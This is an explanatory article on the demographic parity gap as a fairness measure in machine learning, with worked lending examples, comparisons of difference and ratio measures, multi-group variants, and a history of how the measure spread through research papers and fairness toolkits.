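# The demographic parity gap as the usual measure of fairness in machine learning

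## Decisions, groups and demographic parity

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the share of one group that gets a favourable decision from a model, such as a loan or a job interview, and the share of another group that does. Researchers in machine learning, where programs learn rules from past examples, use the gap to check whether a model's decisions vary with sex, race, age or a similar characteristic. When the two shares are equal, the gap is zero and the decisions meet the condition called demographic parity or statistical parity.

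### From a person's data to a decision

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. It uses features, which are the recorded facts about a person available to the decision-maker, such as income, credit history and time in their current job. Developers train the classifier on past cases with known outcomes, then apply it to people whose outcomes are not yet known.

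Decisions are usually made in two steps. The model gives each person a score that estimates the probability of the favourable outcome. The decision-maker sets a threshold, and everyone whose score reaches it gets the favourable decision. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan justify this method statistically in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning. If the score equals the true probability of the outcome given the features, a threshold of one half produces the fewest errors. The best threshold changes when one kind of error is worse than the other. As an illustration, they suppose that a bad loan costs the lender six times what a repaid loan earns. A loan then breaks even at a repayment probability of 6/7, about 0.86, so a profit-seeking lender would refuse anyone below that.

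A fairness check then requires sorting people into groups by a characteristic called the sensitive attribute. The choice of attribute limits what the check can find. For example, comparing men and women does not show whether decisions differ by race.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 600 in group A and 400 in group B. In group A, 360 applicants (60%) would repay a loan, and in group B, 160 (40%) would. These percentages are the groups' base rates. The lender approves 300 applicants from group A and 120 from group B, so its selection rates are 50% and 30%.

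Base rates differ between groups in most of the datasets used to test fairness methods. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) tabulates several examples. In a German credit dataset, 73% of people over 25 count as good risks, against 58% of those aged 25 or under. In a widely used set of US census records, 31% of the men and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000. But recorded base rates can be wrong if the records are biased. In one of the paper's examples, policing that targets poorer neighbourhoods skews American crime data against Black citizens.

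In the lender's case, the base rates and the selection rates both differ by 20 percentage points, but only by coincidence. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, point out that the two differences depend on different things. With accurate scores, the difference in base rates equals the difference between the groups' average scores, while the difference in selection rates depends only on the share of each group that clears the threshold. Suppose the lender knew only its applicants' group, and scored everyone in group A at 0.6 and everyone in group B at 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would approve all of group A and none of group B, while a threshold of 0.3 would approve everybody.

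### Demographic parity as independence

Demographic parity is the condition that the model's output is statistically independent of the sensitive attribute. Independence means that knowing a person's group does not help anyone to guess the output, and knowing the output does not help anyone to guess the group. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups this comes down to one equation:

P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

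Equal selection rates are enough, because the refusal rate is one minus the selection rate. The lender's decisions fail the condition because group A makes up 60% of the applicants but 71% of those approved (300 of 420), so an approved applicant is more likely to be from A than an applicant picked at random. To reach parity with the same 420 loans, the lender would have to approve 42% of each group, which is 252 people from A and 168 from B. It could also meet the condition by approving everyone or no one, or by drawing lots.

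The equation contains no term for who would repay. Weerts therefore concludes in *Group Fairness Metrics* that a perfect classifier cannot satisfy demographic parity when base rates differ. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the 360 applicants in one group and the 160 in the other who would repay, giving selection rates of 60% and 40%. The equation cannot settle whether this counts against parity as an aim or against using repayment as the yardstick, because that is a moral question.

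The condition is more demanding for scores, because a score can take many values. The share of people who score below 0.3 must be the same in both groups, and so must the share below 0.31, and so on for every possible value. Equal averages are not enough. If scores meet this condition, any threshold that applies to everyone gives equal selection rates. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that thresholds that differ by group may break this parity. Such thresholds can also equalise selection rates when the scores are unequal. Our lender could lower the threshold for group B until 200 of its members passed, which would make both selection rates 50% without changing the scores. The difference between parity in scores and parity in decisions matters wherever one firm produces a score and others use it, as with American credit scores, because each lender sets its own threshold.

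These conditions have several names in the literature. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, call the field's terminology and notation "wildly inconsistent". Some authors call demographic parity "independence" or "group fairness". Höltgen and Oliver use "disparate impact", a term from US discrimination law, for the difference in selection rates.

### Why leaving out the sensitive attribute does not secure parity

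Withholding the sensitive attribute from a model does not ensure independence, because other features can stand in for it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejects this approach, known as "fairness through unawareness", for that reason. Suppose the lender deletes the group column and approves everyone who has held the same job for three years. If 50% of group A and 30% of group B have done so, the selection rates remain 50% and 30%.

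Such stand-ins, or proxies, are common. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations among the features that can act as proxies in lending. It distinguishes a simple proxy, which is a single feature, from a complex proxy, a set of features that reveals the group only in combination. Complex proxies are hard to weed out by inspection. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of visits to Pinterest, which were slightly correlated with being female in the United States. One visit is weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many weak clues that together permit a fairly accurate guess. A model trained for accuracy will pick up these combinations whenever group membership helps to predict the outcome, even if nobody intends it. Ceccon and colleagues measure the strength of proxies by training a second classifier to predict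 the sensitive attribute from the remaining features and seeing how well it succeeds.

The evidence on how much removing the attribute achieves in practice is mixed. The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Caton and Haas, 2020) cites studies in which leaving it out lowered accuracy and did not reduce discrimination. In a loan-pricing exercise in *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019), excluding forbidden characteristics had a limited effect on disparities, and restricting a wider range of inputs could even increase them. The exercise used Boston mortgage applications from 1990, but the defaults had to be simulated, so it shows that these effects are possible without establishing how large they usually are.

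Höltgen and Oliver found more benefit from dropping the sensitive attribute. They trained pairs of models, one with the attribute and one without it, on US census data and on Swiss data about unemployed people. Dropping the attribute reduced the difference in selection rates by roughly 15% to 80%, while accuracy fell by less than 1% and sometimes rose. This is partly because of how logistic regression works. It adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. When sex is an input, it applies the same penalty to every woman, which changes scores near one half the most, and the threshold is often there. In an example that predicted New York incomes from only sex and education, the model classified men as high earners if they had at least an associate's degree, but women only if they had at least a master's. Removing sex as an input lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 69.9%.

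Removing the attribute can therefore be well worth trying, but an 80% reduction still leaves a fifth of the difference. Removal guarantees parity only if all the remaining features, taken together, are independent of the group. A lender can hardly expect that when base rates differ, because a feature that tracked repayment perfectly would itself split the groups 60 to 40.

### Conditions that depend on the true outcome

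Other fairness conditions compare the decision or the score with the actual outcome, so they require a more detailed count of the lender's decisions. The numbers below are one possible set consistent with the selection rates. "Positive" here means approved, though in work on predicting default it often means the opposite.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 270 | 108 |
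| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 90 | 52 |
| Would not repay, approved (false positives) | 30 | 12 |
| Would not repay, refused (true negatives) | 210 | 228 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 67.5% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 5% |

Equal opportunity requires that people who have the favourable outcome be selected at the same rate in every group. For the lender, this means that applicants who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in A as in B. The lender does not meet this condition, since the true positive rates are 75% and 67.5%. Equalized odds is stricter because it also requires equal false positive rates, so applicants who would not repay must have the same chance of a loan in A as in B too. Hardt and colleagues proposed both conditions as alternatives to demographic parity.

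A score is calibrated by group if it can be read as a probability within each group. For example, among applicants who score 0.7, 70% repay in each group. The table cannot show whether a score is calibrated because it contains only decisions, but it does show a related fact: 90% of the approved applicants in each group would repay.

Equal selection rates do not guarantee equal opportunity. In a teaching example about university admissions from Google's *Fairness*, a model accepts 16 of 80 majority students and 4 of 20 minority students, which is 20% of each group. But 35 of the majority students and 15 of the minority students are qualified, and the model accepts 46% of the qualified majority students and 27% of the qualified minority students.

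The conditions can also exclude one another. A group's selection rate is its true positive rate times its base rate, plus its false positive rate times the share who would not repay. If the lender met equalized odds, its selection rates would differ by

(true positive rate − false positive rate) × (0.6 − 0.4)

which is zero only if good and bad risks have the same chance of approval, and then the score is useless for lending. Calibration by group conflicts with parity in scores for a simpler reason: calibrated scores average 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, so their distributions cannot match. Equal opportunity on its own is compatible with equal selection rates, at a price. If the lender approved 120 good risks and 80 bad ones from group B, the true positive rate there would be 75% and the selection rate 50%, the same as in group A. The false positive rate in group B would rise from 5%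 to 33%.

Demographic parity is the only one of these conditions that anyone can check without knowing the true outcome. The lender can compute its selection rates on the day it decides. To check the other conditions, it must know who repays, and it learns that only for the 420 people who get loans. The table includes the 90 and 52 good risks it turned away because the example stipulates them; a real lender would have to estimate those numbers. Calibration is slightly easier to check, because the lender can at least test the scores above its threshold. Even for borrowers, who "repays" depends on the definition. In the Federal Reserve data that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan analyse, people are classed as poor performers if, among other things, they fell 90 days behind on any one account.

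### An idea, a condition and a measure

Discussions of fairness in machine learning often fail to distinguish between a moral idea, a statistical condition and a number. The idea might be that both groups have an equal claim to credit. The condition, equal selection rates, is one attempt to express that idea in terms of probabilities, and a set of decisions either meets it or does not. The number measures how far the decisions are from meeting the condition, which in the lender's case is 20 percentage points.

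Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain why it helps to keep these apart. They borrow the social sciences' distinction between a construct, which nobody can observe directly, and the observable quantity researchers use in its place. Socioeconomic status is a construct, and income is a common substitute for it, though a poor one for a wealthy student with no salary. Fairness is also a construct, and people have never agreed on what it means. A person who thinks that only applicants who would repay have an equal claim to credit will prefer equal opportunity to demographic parity, and no calculation can refute that preference. Two people who accept demographic parity may still disagree about the much more technical question of whether to subtract the selection rates or divide them.

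Their main example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants rated high risk went on to reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Both findings were about the same scores. Jacobs and Wallach argue that the dispute was really about values, but was conducted in mathematics that the people most affected could not easily follow. The lender could face the same dispute. It can point out that 90% of its borrowers in each group repay, and a critic can answer that creditworthy applicants in group B get loans less often than those in group A.

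*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) requires a formal measure to represent the informal notion of fairness behind it, whichever notion that is. One measure of equality fails this requirement because it can stay low even when some people face severe discrimination, if they make up a small enough share of the population.

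## The gap as a number: differences, averages and ratios

Developers usually measure departures from demographic parity by subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's. The main alternative is to divide one rate by the other. The two methods can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### The formulas

For the lender, which approves 50% of group A and 30% of group B, the signed decision gap is

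P(approved | A) − P(approved | B) = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20

or 20 percentage points. The sign shows which group has the higher rate, as long as the reader knows the order of subtraction. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) numbers the groups 0 and 1 and subtracts the second rate from the first, so a positive value means that group 0 has the higher rate. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's, which would make the lender's gap −0.20 if B is the unprivileged group. The absolute decision gap avoids this confusion by dropping the sign:

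|P(approved | A) − P(approved | B)| = 0.20

The price is that a lender approving 30% of A and 50% of B would have the same gap.

The score gap uses average scores in place of selection rates:

average score in A − average score in B = 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20

again with or without the sign, and assuming accurate scores. The decision gap is a special case of the same formula. If each approval counts as 1 and each refusal as 0, a group's average is its selection rate. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, accordingly lists both under the name "mean difference".

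The signed score gap also equals the average of the signed decision gaps over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If everyone in group A scores 0.6 and everyone in group B scores 0.4, the decision gap is 1 for thresholds between those scores and 0 for all others, so the average gap is 0.2. The score gap is therefore a reasonable summary when nobody knows which threshold users will choose, but a poor guide to the gap at any particular threshold.

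The selection-rate ratio is

lower selection rate ÷ higher selection rate = 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60

The ratio of the lower approval rate to the higher equals 1 at parity and 0 when only one group gets no approvals. Some papers fix in advance which group's rate is the numerator. *Beyond Internal Data* divides the unprivileged group's rate by the privileged group's, so its ratio can exceed 1 and has no upper limit. It calls this ratio "disparate impact", a term Höltgen and Oliver use for the difference between the rates.

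The difference is easy to convert into a number of people. Group B has 400 applicants, so with a gap of 0.20, 80 more of them would have got loans at group A's rate. The ratio compares individual applicants' chances, and here an applicant from B is 60% as likely to get a loan as one from A.

Neither number shows where the disparity comes from. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* separates the signed gap into three sources: the groups' true positive rates (TPR), their false positive rates (FPR) and their base rates. One way to write this is

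gap = base rate of A × (TPR of A − TPR of B)
+ (1 − base rate of A) × (FPR of A − FPR of B)
+ (base rate of A − base rate of B) × (TPR of B − FPR of B)

For the lender, the three terms are 0.045, 0.030 and 0.125. More than half of the gap arises because more people in group A would repay. The rest arises because the lender is more likely to approve people from A, whether or not they would repay. Another lender with equal base rates could have the same gap of 0.20 entirely because it treated similar borrowers differently.

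### When the difference is small and the disparity is large

Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, derive a simple equation that connects the two measures:

1 − ratio = difference ÷ larger rate

For the lender, both sides equal 0.40. The left-hand side is the proportional shortfall, which is the difference between the two rates as a share of the higher one. Because the higher rate cannot exceed 1, the shortfall is never smaller than the difference. Requiring a ratio of at least 0.9 therefore also keeps the difference to 0.1 or less. The reverse does not hold, since rates of 10% and 0% differ by only 0.1 but have a ratio of zero.

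Suppose one model selects 2% of one group and 1% of another, and a second model selects 51% and 50%. The difference is 0.01 for both models, but the ratio is 0.50 for the first and 0.98 for the second. Yeh and colleagues use the first pair as false positive rates in criminal justice, where they would mean that Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled high risk. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, uses both pairs to argue for ratios, and points out that a limit on the difference gives no meaningful limit on the ratio without some knowledge of the rates.

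How much this matters depends on the range in which the rates lie. Yeh and colleagues prove that if both rates are between a and b, the shortfall must be between

difference ÷ b and difference ÷ (a + difference)

If both rates are between 40% and 70%, a difference of 0.1 means a ratio between 0.80 and 0.86. If they are between 1% and 41%, the same difference allows ratios from 0.09 to 0.76. When the rates are high and fall in a narrow range, the choice between difference and ratio hardly matters. For example, between 85% and 94%, a difference of 0.04 always means a ratio of about 0.96.

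They then looked at which combinations of difference and ratio occur on real data, using the COMPAS data to compare Black and white defendants and a lie-detection dataset called LIAR to compare statements by Democrats and Republicans. In each set-up they drew the parameters of a logistic regression model at random 1.5 million times and recorded the difference and the ratio for every model. They compared false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy, not selection rates. Accuracy stayed between about 0.3 and 0.7, and in that range the difference almost determined the ratio. The two error rates ranged from 0 to 1, and the same difference could occur with many different ratios. Leaving out the sensitive attribute and its proxies kept the differences in error rates small, but the shortfall in the ratio still ranged from 0 to 1. A model may therefore meet a limit on the difference without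 anyone having tried to make it fair, and still have a very uneven ratio.

Random parameters produce many models that nobody would use, so Yeh and colleagues also trained models to be both accurate and fair. In one set of runs, they added a fairness penalty to the training objective, based either on the difference or on one minus the ratio. They tried 100 penalty weights, each with 100 random starts. The two penalties gave nearly the same combinations of difference and ratio. By the equation above, a penalty on the ratio is a penalty on the difference with a different weight.

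In the other set they used a Seldonian algorithm, which aims to guarantee with high confidence that the finished model stays within a stated limit. They ran it 1,000 times at each of six limits between 0.025 and 0.2. Here the choice between difference and ratio did matter in some cases. For false negative rates on COMPAS, models with a limit on the difference had widely varying ratios, while in models with a limit on the ratio the two measures moved together. They conclude that researchers should prefer the ratio unless the application gives a reason not to.

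The algebra applies to selection rates as well as error rates, but the experiments transfer less directly. The two measures diverge when rates are near zero. Developers try to push error rates that low, but selection rates are near zero only when the decision-maker has little to give out. The lender's rates of 50% and 30% look unequal on either measure. The recommendation of Yeh and colleagues is much more relevant to an employer that interviews 2% of applicants.

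A difference can also shrink because all the rates fall. Suppose the lender reacts to a recession by approving only 5% of group A and 2% of group B. The gap drops from 0.20 to 0.03, but B's approval rate falls from 60% of A's to 40%. Than makes the same point about error rates. When a model improves for everyone, the difference may narrow while the ratio gets worse.

### The case for differences

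Žliobaitė, by contrast, advised against ratios. She generated artificial datasets of 10,000 people with a known amount of discrimination and checked how accurately each measure recovered it. When only 10% of decisions were favourable and 90% of people belonged to the protected group, the ratios indicated severe discrimination in data that contained almost none. She also found ratios harder to interpret. If the same group's rate is always on top, the ratio lies between 0 and 1 when that group is behind, but ranges from 1 to infinity when the other group is. Dividing the lower rate by the higher removes this asymmetry, but not the exaggeration at low rates.

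She recommended the plain difference only when the groups are of similar size and favourable and unfavourable decisions are about equally common. Otherwise she preferred to divide it by the largest difference that the number of favourable decisions allows. If the lender had given all 420 loans to group A, the selection rates would have been 70% and 0%, so the largest possible gap in A's favour is 0.70. The normalised difference is 0.20 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.29. The correction can be large. If 90% of people belong to the protected group and 90% of all decisions are favourable, the plain difference cannot exceed 0.11 even when every refusal falls on that group.

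A stronger argument for differences is that they do not depend on which outcome one counts. If a model approves 99% of one group and 98% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.99, but the ratio of rejection rates (1% and 2%) is 0.50. The difference is 0.01 either way. The lender's ratio is 0.60 for approvals and 0.71 for rejections.

The ranking of models can reverse depending on whether they are compared by a difference or a ratio, and on which outcome the ratio counts. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2026) compares five face-recognition models by the difference and the ratio between women's and men's error rates. On white faces, the fifth model recognised 95.78% of women and 98.78% of men. This was the smallest difference of the five but the worst ratio, because the model missed women 3.46 times as often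 as men. The first model recognised 76.67% of women and 86.22% of men, which was the largest difference but the best ratio, because it missed women only 1.69 times as often. Using the ratio of recognition rates instead of error rates reverses this order, giving the fifth model the best ratio (0.97) and the first the worst (0.89). Anyone who reports a ratio should therefore say which outcome it counts and why that outcome is the important one.

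Ivrissimtzis and colleagues also object that when both rates are close to zero, a tiny change in either can change the ratio greatly. They propose a third measure, the number of test cases needed to detect the disparity statistically. A lower number means more bias. By their formula, error rates of 20% and 30% require 319 cases, while rates of 0% and 10% require only 42, although the difference is 0.10 in both pairs.

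Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, showed photographs of faces to eight vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and counted adverse answers, such as a judgement that the person looks sick. In the healthcare questions, InternVL3 gave adverse answers for 0.9% of Black faces and 0.1% of Asian faces. The difference is only 0.8 percentage points, but the first rate is nine times the second. Llama 3.2 Vision gave adverse answers for 58.0% of men and 46.2% of women, a difference of 11.8 points and a ratio of 1.3. Khazaie and colleagues therefore report both differences and ratios. The ninefold ratio is unstable, however, because it depends on very few adverse answers. The test set has 171 Asian faces and six healthcare questions with an adverse option, so 0.1% is about one answer out of 1,026, and a second would have roughly halved the ratio.

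Than accepts that ratios can exaggerate trivial disparities and suggests setting a floor, which replaces the rate in the denominator whenever that rate is lower. With a floor of 1%, rates of 0.3% and 0.1% would give a ratio of 0.3 instead of 3. Whoever chooses the floor therefore also decides which disparities count as trivial.

The dispute is partly about what the measure is for. When a benefit is scarce or a harm is rare, people are likely to care about relative chances, so a ratio is suitable if the counts are large enough. A difference is suitable for showing how many people a disparity affects. Publishing the selection rates lets readers calculate either measure.

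### More than two groups or outcomes

With three or more groups there are several gaps, so measuring disparity means choosing which groups to compare and how to combine the results. Žliobaitė lists three options: compare every pair of groups, compare each group with everyone else, or compare each group with a reference group. She suggests reporting either the largest result or a sum weighted by group size, and favours the largest after conversations with legal experts. Each group can also be compared with the whole population.

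These choices can change the result by a factor of three. Suppose the lender also approves 60 of 100 applicants from a group C, which makes its overall selection rate 43.6%.

| Method | Gap |
|---|---|
| Largest gap between any two groups | 0.30 (B and C) |
| Average of the three pairwise gaps | 0.20 |
| Largest gap from group A as the reference | 0.20 (B) |
| Largest gap between one group and everyone else | 0.21 (B) |
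| Largest gap from the overall rate | 0.16 (C) |
| Average gap from the overall rate, weighted by group size | 0.099 |

Using the majority as the reference group can miss the largest disparity. In *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026), about three quarters of the people in the calibration sample were White, yet the predictions for Black and Asian adults were the furthest apart. That experiment measured the distance between whole distributions of predictions, but the same problem occurs with selection rates, as groups B and C show.

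The largest pairwise gap cannot miss such a pair, and recent papers often use it, but a handful of people can determine its value. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, computed it for six racial groups in the COMPAS data. The test set had 1,235 defendants, of whom seven were Asian and one was Native American. A group with one member can only have a selection rate of 0% or 100%. For one type of model the largest gap was 0.857, or six sevenths, as one would expect from a group of seven. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people in the test set, which removed just those eight defendants, the gap fell to 0.361. A minimum group size makes the number more reliable, but it leaves the model's treatment of the smallest groups unchecked.

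Adding a group cannot reduce the largest pairwise gap, so studies that divide people more finely tend to report larger gaps. This matters especially when researchers combine attributes, for example by treating foreign women, foreign men, local women and local men as four groups.

Many decisions, such as assigning a credit tier, have more than two outcomes. Demographic parity then requires each outcome to be equally common in every group. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) computes the gap for every outcome and every pair of groups and reports the largest. It also mentions an alternative that limits how far each group's rate may deviate, in relative terms, from the population average.

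Their experiments show that reducing such a problem to a yes-or-no question can hide a large gap. They sorted people in US census records into three classes: low income with low education, low income with high education, and high income. The largest gap between women and men in the model's predictions was 0.32, in the second class. When they counted the first class against the other two, the same model had a gap of 0.05, so an auditor who picked that class would have concluded that the model was close to parity. A model trained specifically on that two-way question had a gap of 0.02. The gap in the third class was 0.27. The shares of the three classes must add up to 100% in each group, so the gap in the second class equals the sum of the opposite gaps in the other two.

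### The convention that a gap below 0.1 is acceptable

Researchers often need a cut-off to decide whether a gap is small enough. Narla treats a gap below 0.1 as broadly acceptable, citing common practice in the fairness literature, but describes this as a research convention, not a legal standard. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) leaves the cut-off to the application and to policy. Its example uses 0.05, which would accept selection rates of 60% and 56% but reject 60% and 52%.

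A fixed tolerance works badly when selection rates are low. If a scholarship fund accepts 10% of applicants from one group and 1% from another, the gap is 0.09, which is within a tolerance of 0.1, even though applicants from the first group are ten times as likely to be accepted. If a school admits 90% of one group and 79% of another, the gap of 0.11 exceeds the tolerance, even though applicants from the second group are about 88% as likely to be admitted as those from the first.

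The equation from Yeh and colleagues shows that a gap below the conventional limit of 0.1 guarantees a ratio above 0.8, the figure in the American four-fifths rule for employment, only if the higher selection rate is at least 50%. If every group's selection rate is below 10%, the gap is always below 0.1.

One of Narla's examples falls into this range. A model trained on data from Lending Club, an American loan company, predicted default for fewer than 4% of borrowers in every income bracket. Its gap was 0.024, well within the convention. But it flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.78 times as often as those in the highest, although their actual default rate was 1.44 times as high.

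The tolerance also depends on how the gap is computed. In the example with three groups, the lender passes if it reports the weighted average of 0.099 but fails by a wide margin if it reports the largest pairwise gap of 0.30. The tolerance should also shrink as selection rates fall. One option is to allow a gap of up to a fifth of the higher selection rate, which is the same as requiring a ratio of at least 0.8.

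## How the gap became the usual measure

The demographic parity gap was the most common measure of fairness in a survey of 324 experimental papers on making classifiers fairer, although fewer than half of the papers used it. Researchers in Eindhoven introduced it to the field in 2009 and 2010 with a fairly modest justification. It then spread along with the datasets, comparison methods and software that later researchers reused.

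### How common the gap is

Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, collected 341 publications, 324 of which report experiments, and counted the fairness measures in them. These were the most common:

| Measure | Papers | Share of 324 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates (the gap) | 136 | 42% |
| Equal opportunity | 91 | 28% |
| Ratio of selection rates | 60 | 19% |
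| Equalized odds | 51 | 16% |
| Difference in false positive rates | 38 | 12% |
| Difference in accuracy | 29 | 9% |

Far more papers used the gap than equal opportunity, but 188 of the 324 papers did not use it. Between 136 and 196 papers used the gap, the ratio or both, so it is unclear whether most papers compared selection rates. The field as a whole used 109 different measures.

The average paper used two measures, but 45% used only one. In those papers, whether a method seemed to make a model fairer depended on a single number. The survey does not report which measure those papers used.

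The count is also several years old, since Hort and colleagues ran their searches in October 2021 and July 2022. They included only methods that reduce bias in classifiers for tabular data (data in rows and columns), so the count doesn't cover research that used only images or text, or how companies check their own systems.

In two newer counts, studies used the gap about as often as its main alternatives. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) found 21 papers from January 2023 to early March 2024 that measured a model's fairness. Eleven used equal opportunity, ten used demographic parity and eight used equalized odds. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 studies from software engineering, with a search updated in September 2025. Of these, 26 used the average odds difference, which averages the gaps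 in true positive and false positive rates, 25 used the parity gap, 24 used equal opportunity and 13 used the selection-rate ratio.

The samples are too different for these figures to show that the gap has become less common since 2022. Barr and colleagues had a sample of only 21 papers and did not separate differences from ratios. Nepomuceno and Petrillo searched one database for papers containing the words "software" and "fairness".

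Researchers now seem to report the parity gap mostly alongside other measures. Nepomuceno and Petrillo list the studies behind each of their totals, and the lists overlap heavily. Of the 25 studies that used the parity gap, 21 also used average odds, and 17 used both average odds and equal opportunity. Only two used none of the other group measures listed.

Recent papers still treat the gap as a normal choice. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) calls demographic parity and equal opportunity "two standard fairness measures". *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) describes demographic parity as "widely used" and measures departures from it by the gap. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on automated machine learning in human resources, lists the gap among measures that researchers have used "extensively". In the 2026 evaluation, Narla computed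 the gap and the corresponding difference for equalized odds in all eight domains, but the selection-rate ratio only in some.

*Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) is a counterexample. Its main measure is the difference between groups in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people with a condition above people without it, and the parity gap is secondary. The paper attributes part of the parity gap in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, to possible differences in how common the conditions are at different ages. If older patients are ill more often, a hospital has little reason to want equal rates of diagnosis.

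### From a discrimination score to a library function

The gap came into machine learning from data mining, the search for patterns in large databases. *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), a workshop paper, set the problem of finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given two-valued attribute. Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer took up the same problem in *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010). Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence. They tried three ways of making its predictions independent of a person's group:

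- changing the probability of a positive decision;
- training a separate model for each group and balancing the two;
- adding a hidden variable for the label that an unbiased process would have given.

Calders and Verwer measured success by the signed decision gap, which other researchers began to call the Calders-Verwer score. Their 2010 paper has since won a Test of Time Award (TU Delft, *Test of Time Award for CYS paper*, 2020).

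Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, explained why they subtracted the rates. A statistician who wanted to know whether a difference between men's and women's hiring rates could be due to chance might use a two-sample t test, which divides the difference between the two rates by a measure of its uncertainty:

t = (rate for men − rate for women) ÷ standard error

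The test indicates whether there is discrimination but not how severe it is. Kamiran and Calders therefore used the numerator of the fraction, which is a difference, to measure severity. They called this choice "not unreasonable" and said similar arguments would support a ratio or a measure from information theory. They preferred the difference because it made statistical sense and had a clear, intuitive meaning. They wanted a workable score for their own experiments and did not claim it was the best one.

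The difference also made the algebra of their methods simple. One method, which they called massaging, changes some of the labels in the training data before anyone trains a model. It turns negative labels into positive ones in the disadvantaged group and does the reverse for the same number of people in the other group. The number of pairs to change is

gap × size of group A × size of group B ÷ total number of people

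The lender's groups have base rates that differ by 0.20, so this gives 0.20 × 600 × 400 ÷ 1,000 = 48 pairs. After the change, 312 people in A and 208 in B have positive labels, or 52% of each group.

They also proved that the smallest loss of accuracy needed to reduce a perfect classifier's gap is proportional to the reduction. For the lender, that loss is the smaller group's share of applicants times the reduction, or 0.4 × 0.20, which is 8 percentage points. This corresponds to approving 80 people in group B who would not repay.

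*Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) is an example of how the score passed to other researchers. Kamishima and colleagues had their own measure, based on mutual information, which is how much a person's sex reveals about the prediction. But they tested their method on the census data that Calders and Verwer had used, prepared the features the same way, compared their results with the earlier method and reported the Calders-Verwer score next to their own measure.

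| Model | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85.1% | 0.189 |
| With a fairness penalty, weight 5 | 84.2% | 0.143 |
| With a fairness penalty, weight 15 | 80.1% | 0.050 |
| With a fairness penalty, weight 30 | 76.9% | 0.010 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.2% | 0.332 |
| Calders and Verwer's two-model method | 81.3% | −0.002 |

The older method did better by this score, since it almost eliminated the gap and was more accurate than the new method was at its two stronger settings. Kamishima and colleagues defended their method by arguing that the older one adjusts everyone in a group equally, while theirs can rely more on features unrelated to sex. They reported the gap even though it cannot measure that advantage.

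Cynthia Dwork and colleagues brought demographic parity to a wider audience in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), one of the most cited works in the collection of Hort and colleagues. Although the paper's central idea is instead that similar individuals should get similar treatment, *Resource-constrained Fairness* cites it as the source for demographic parity.

A year later, Richard Zemel and colleagues published *Learning Fair Representations*. Their method converts each person's data into a new set of numbers that should reveal as little as possible about the person's group. They measured discrimination by the score gap, and they also measured consistency, which compares each person's prediction with those of the most similar people in the data. Later researchers used the gap far more often than consistency, which Hort and colleagues found used in only four papers.

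In 2016 Moritz Hardt, who co-proposed the equal opportunity measure that year, wrote that dozens of papers had put forward some version of demographic parity as a fairness criterion. Hardt warned against adopting it as a general measure, because it can allow unfair decisions and rule out accurate ones.

Most of the gap's use came after this warning. Hort and colleagues found three to seven publications a year from 2009 to 2016, so at most 56 in total. Even if all of them used the gap, 80 of the 136 papers that used it would date from 2017 or later. Researchers also took up equal opportunity, but the overlapping lists from Nepomuceno and Petrillo suggest that many used both measures instead of switching.

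From 2018 onwards, free software included ready-made functions for computing the gap. *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml*, a tutorial from FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, uses the "mean difference" to look for discrimination in a German credit dataset. The same quantity appears as the "statistical parity difference" in AI Fairness 360, a larger toolkit from IBM, and as the "demographic parity difference" in Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft.

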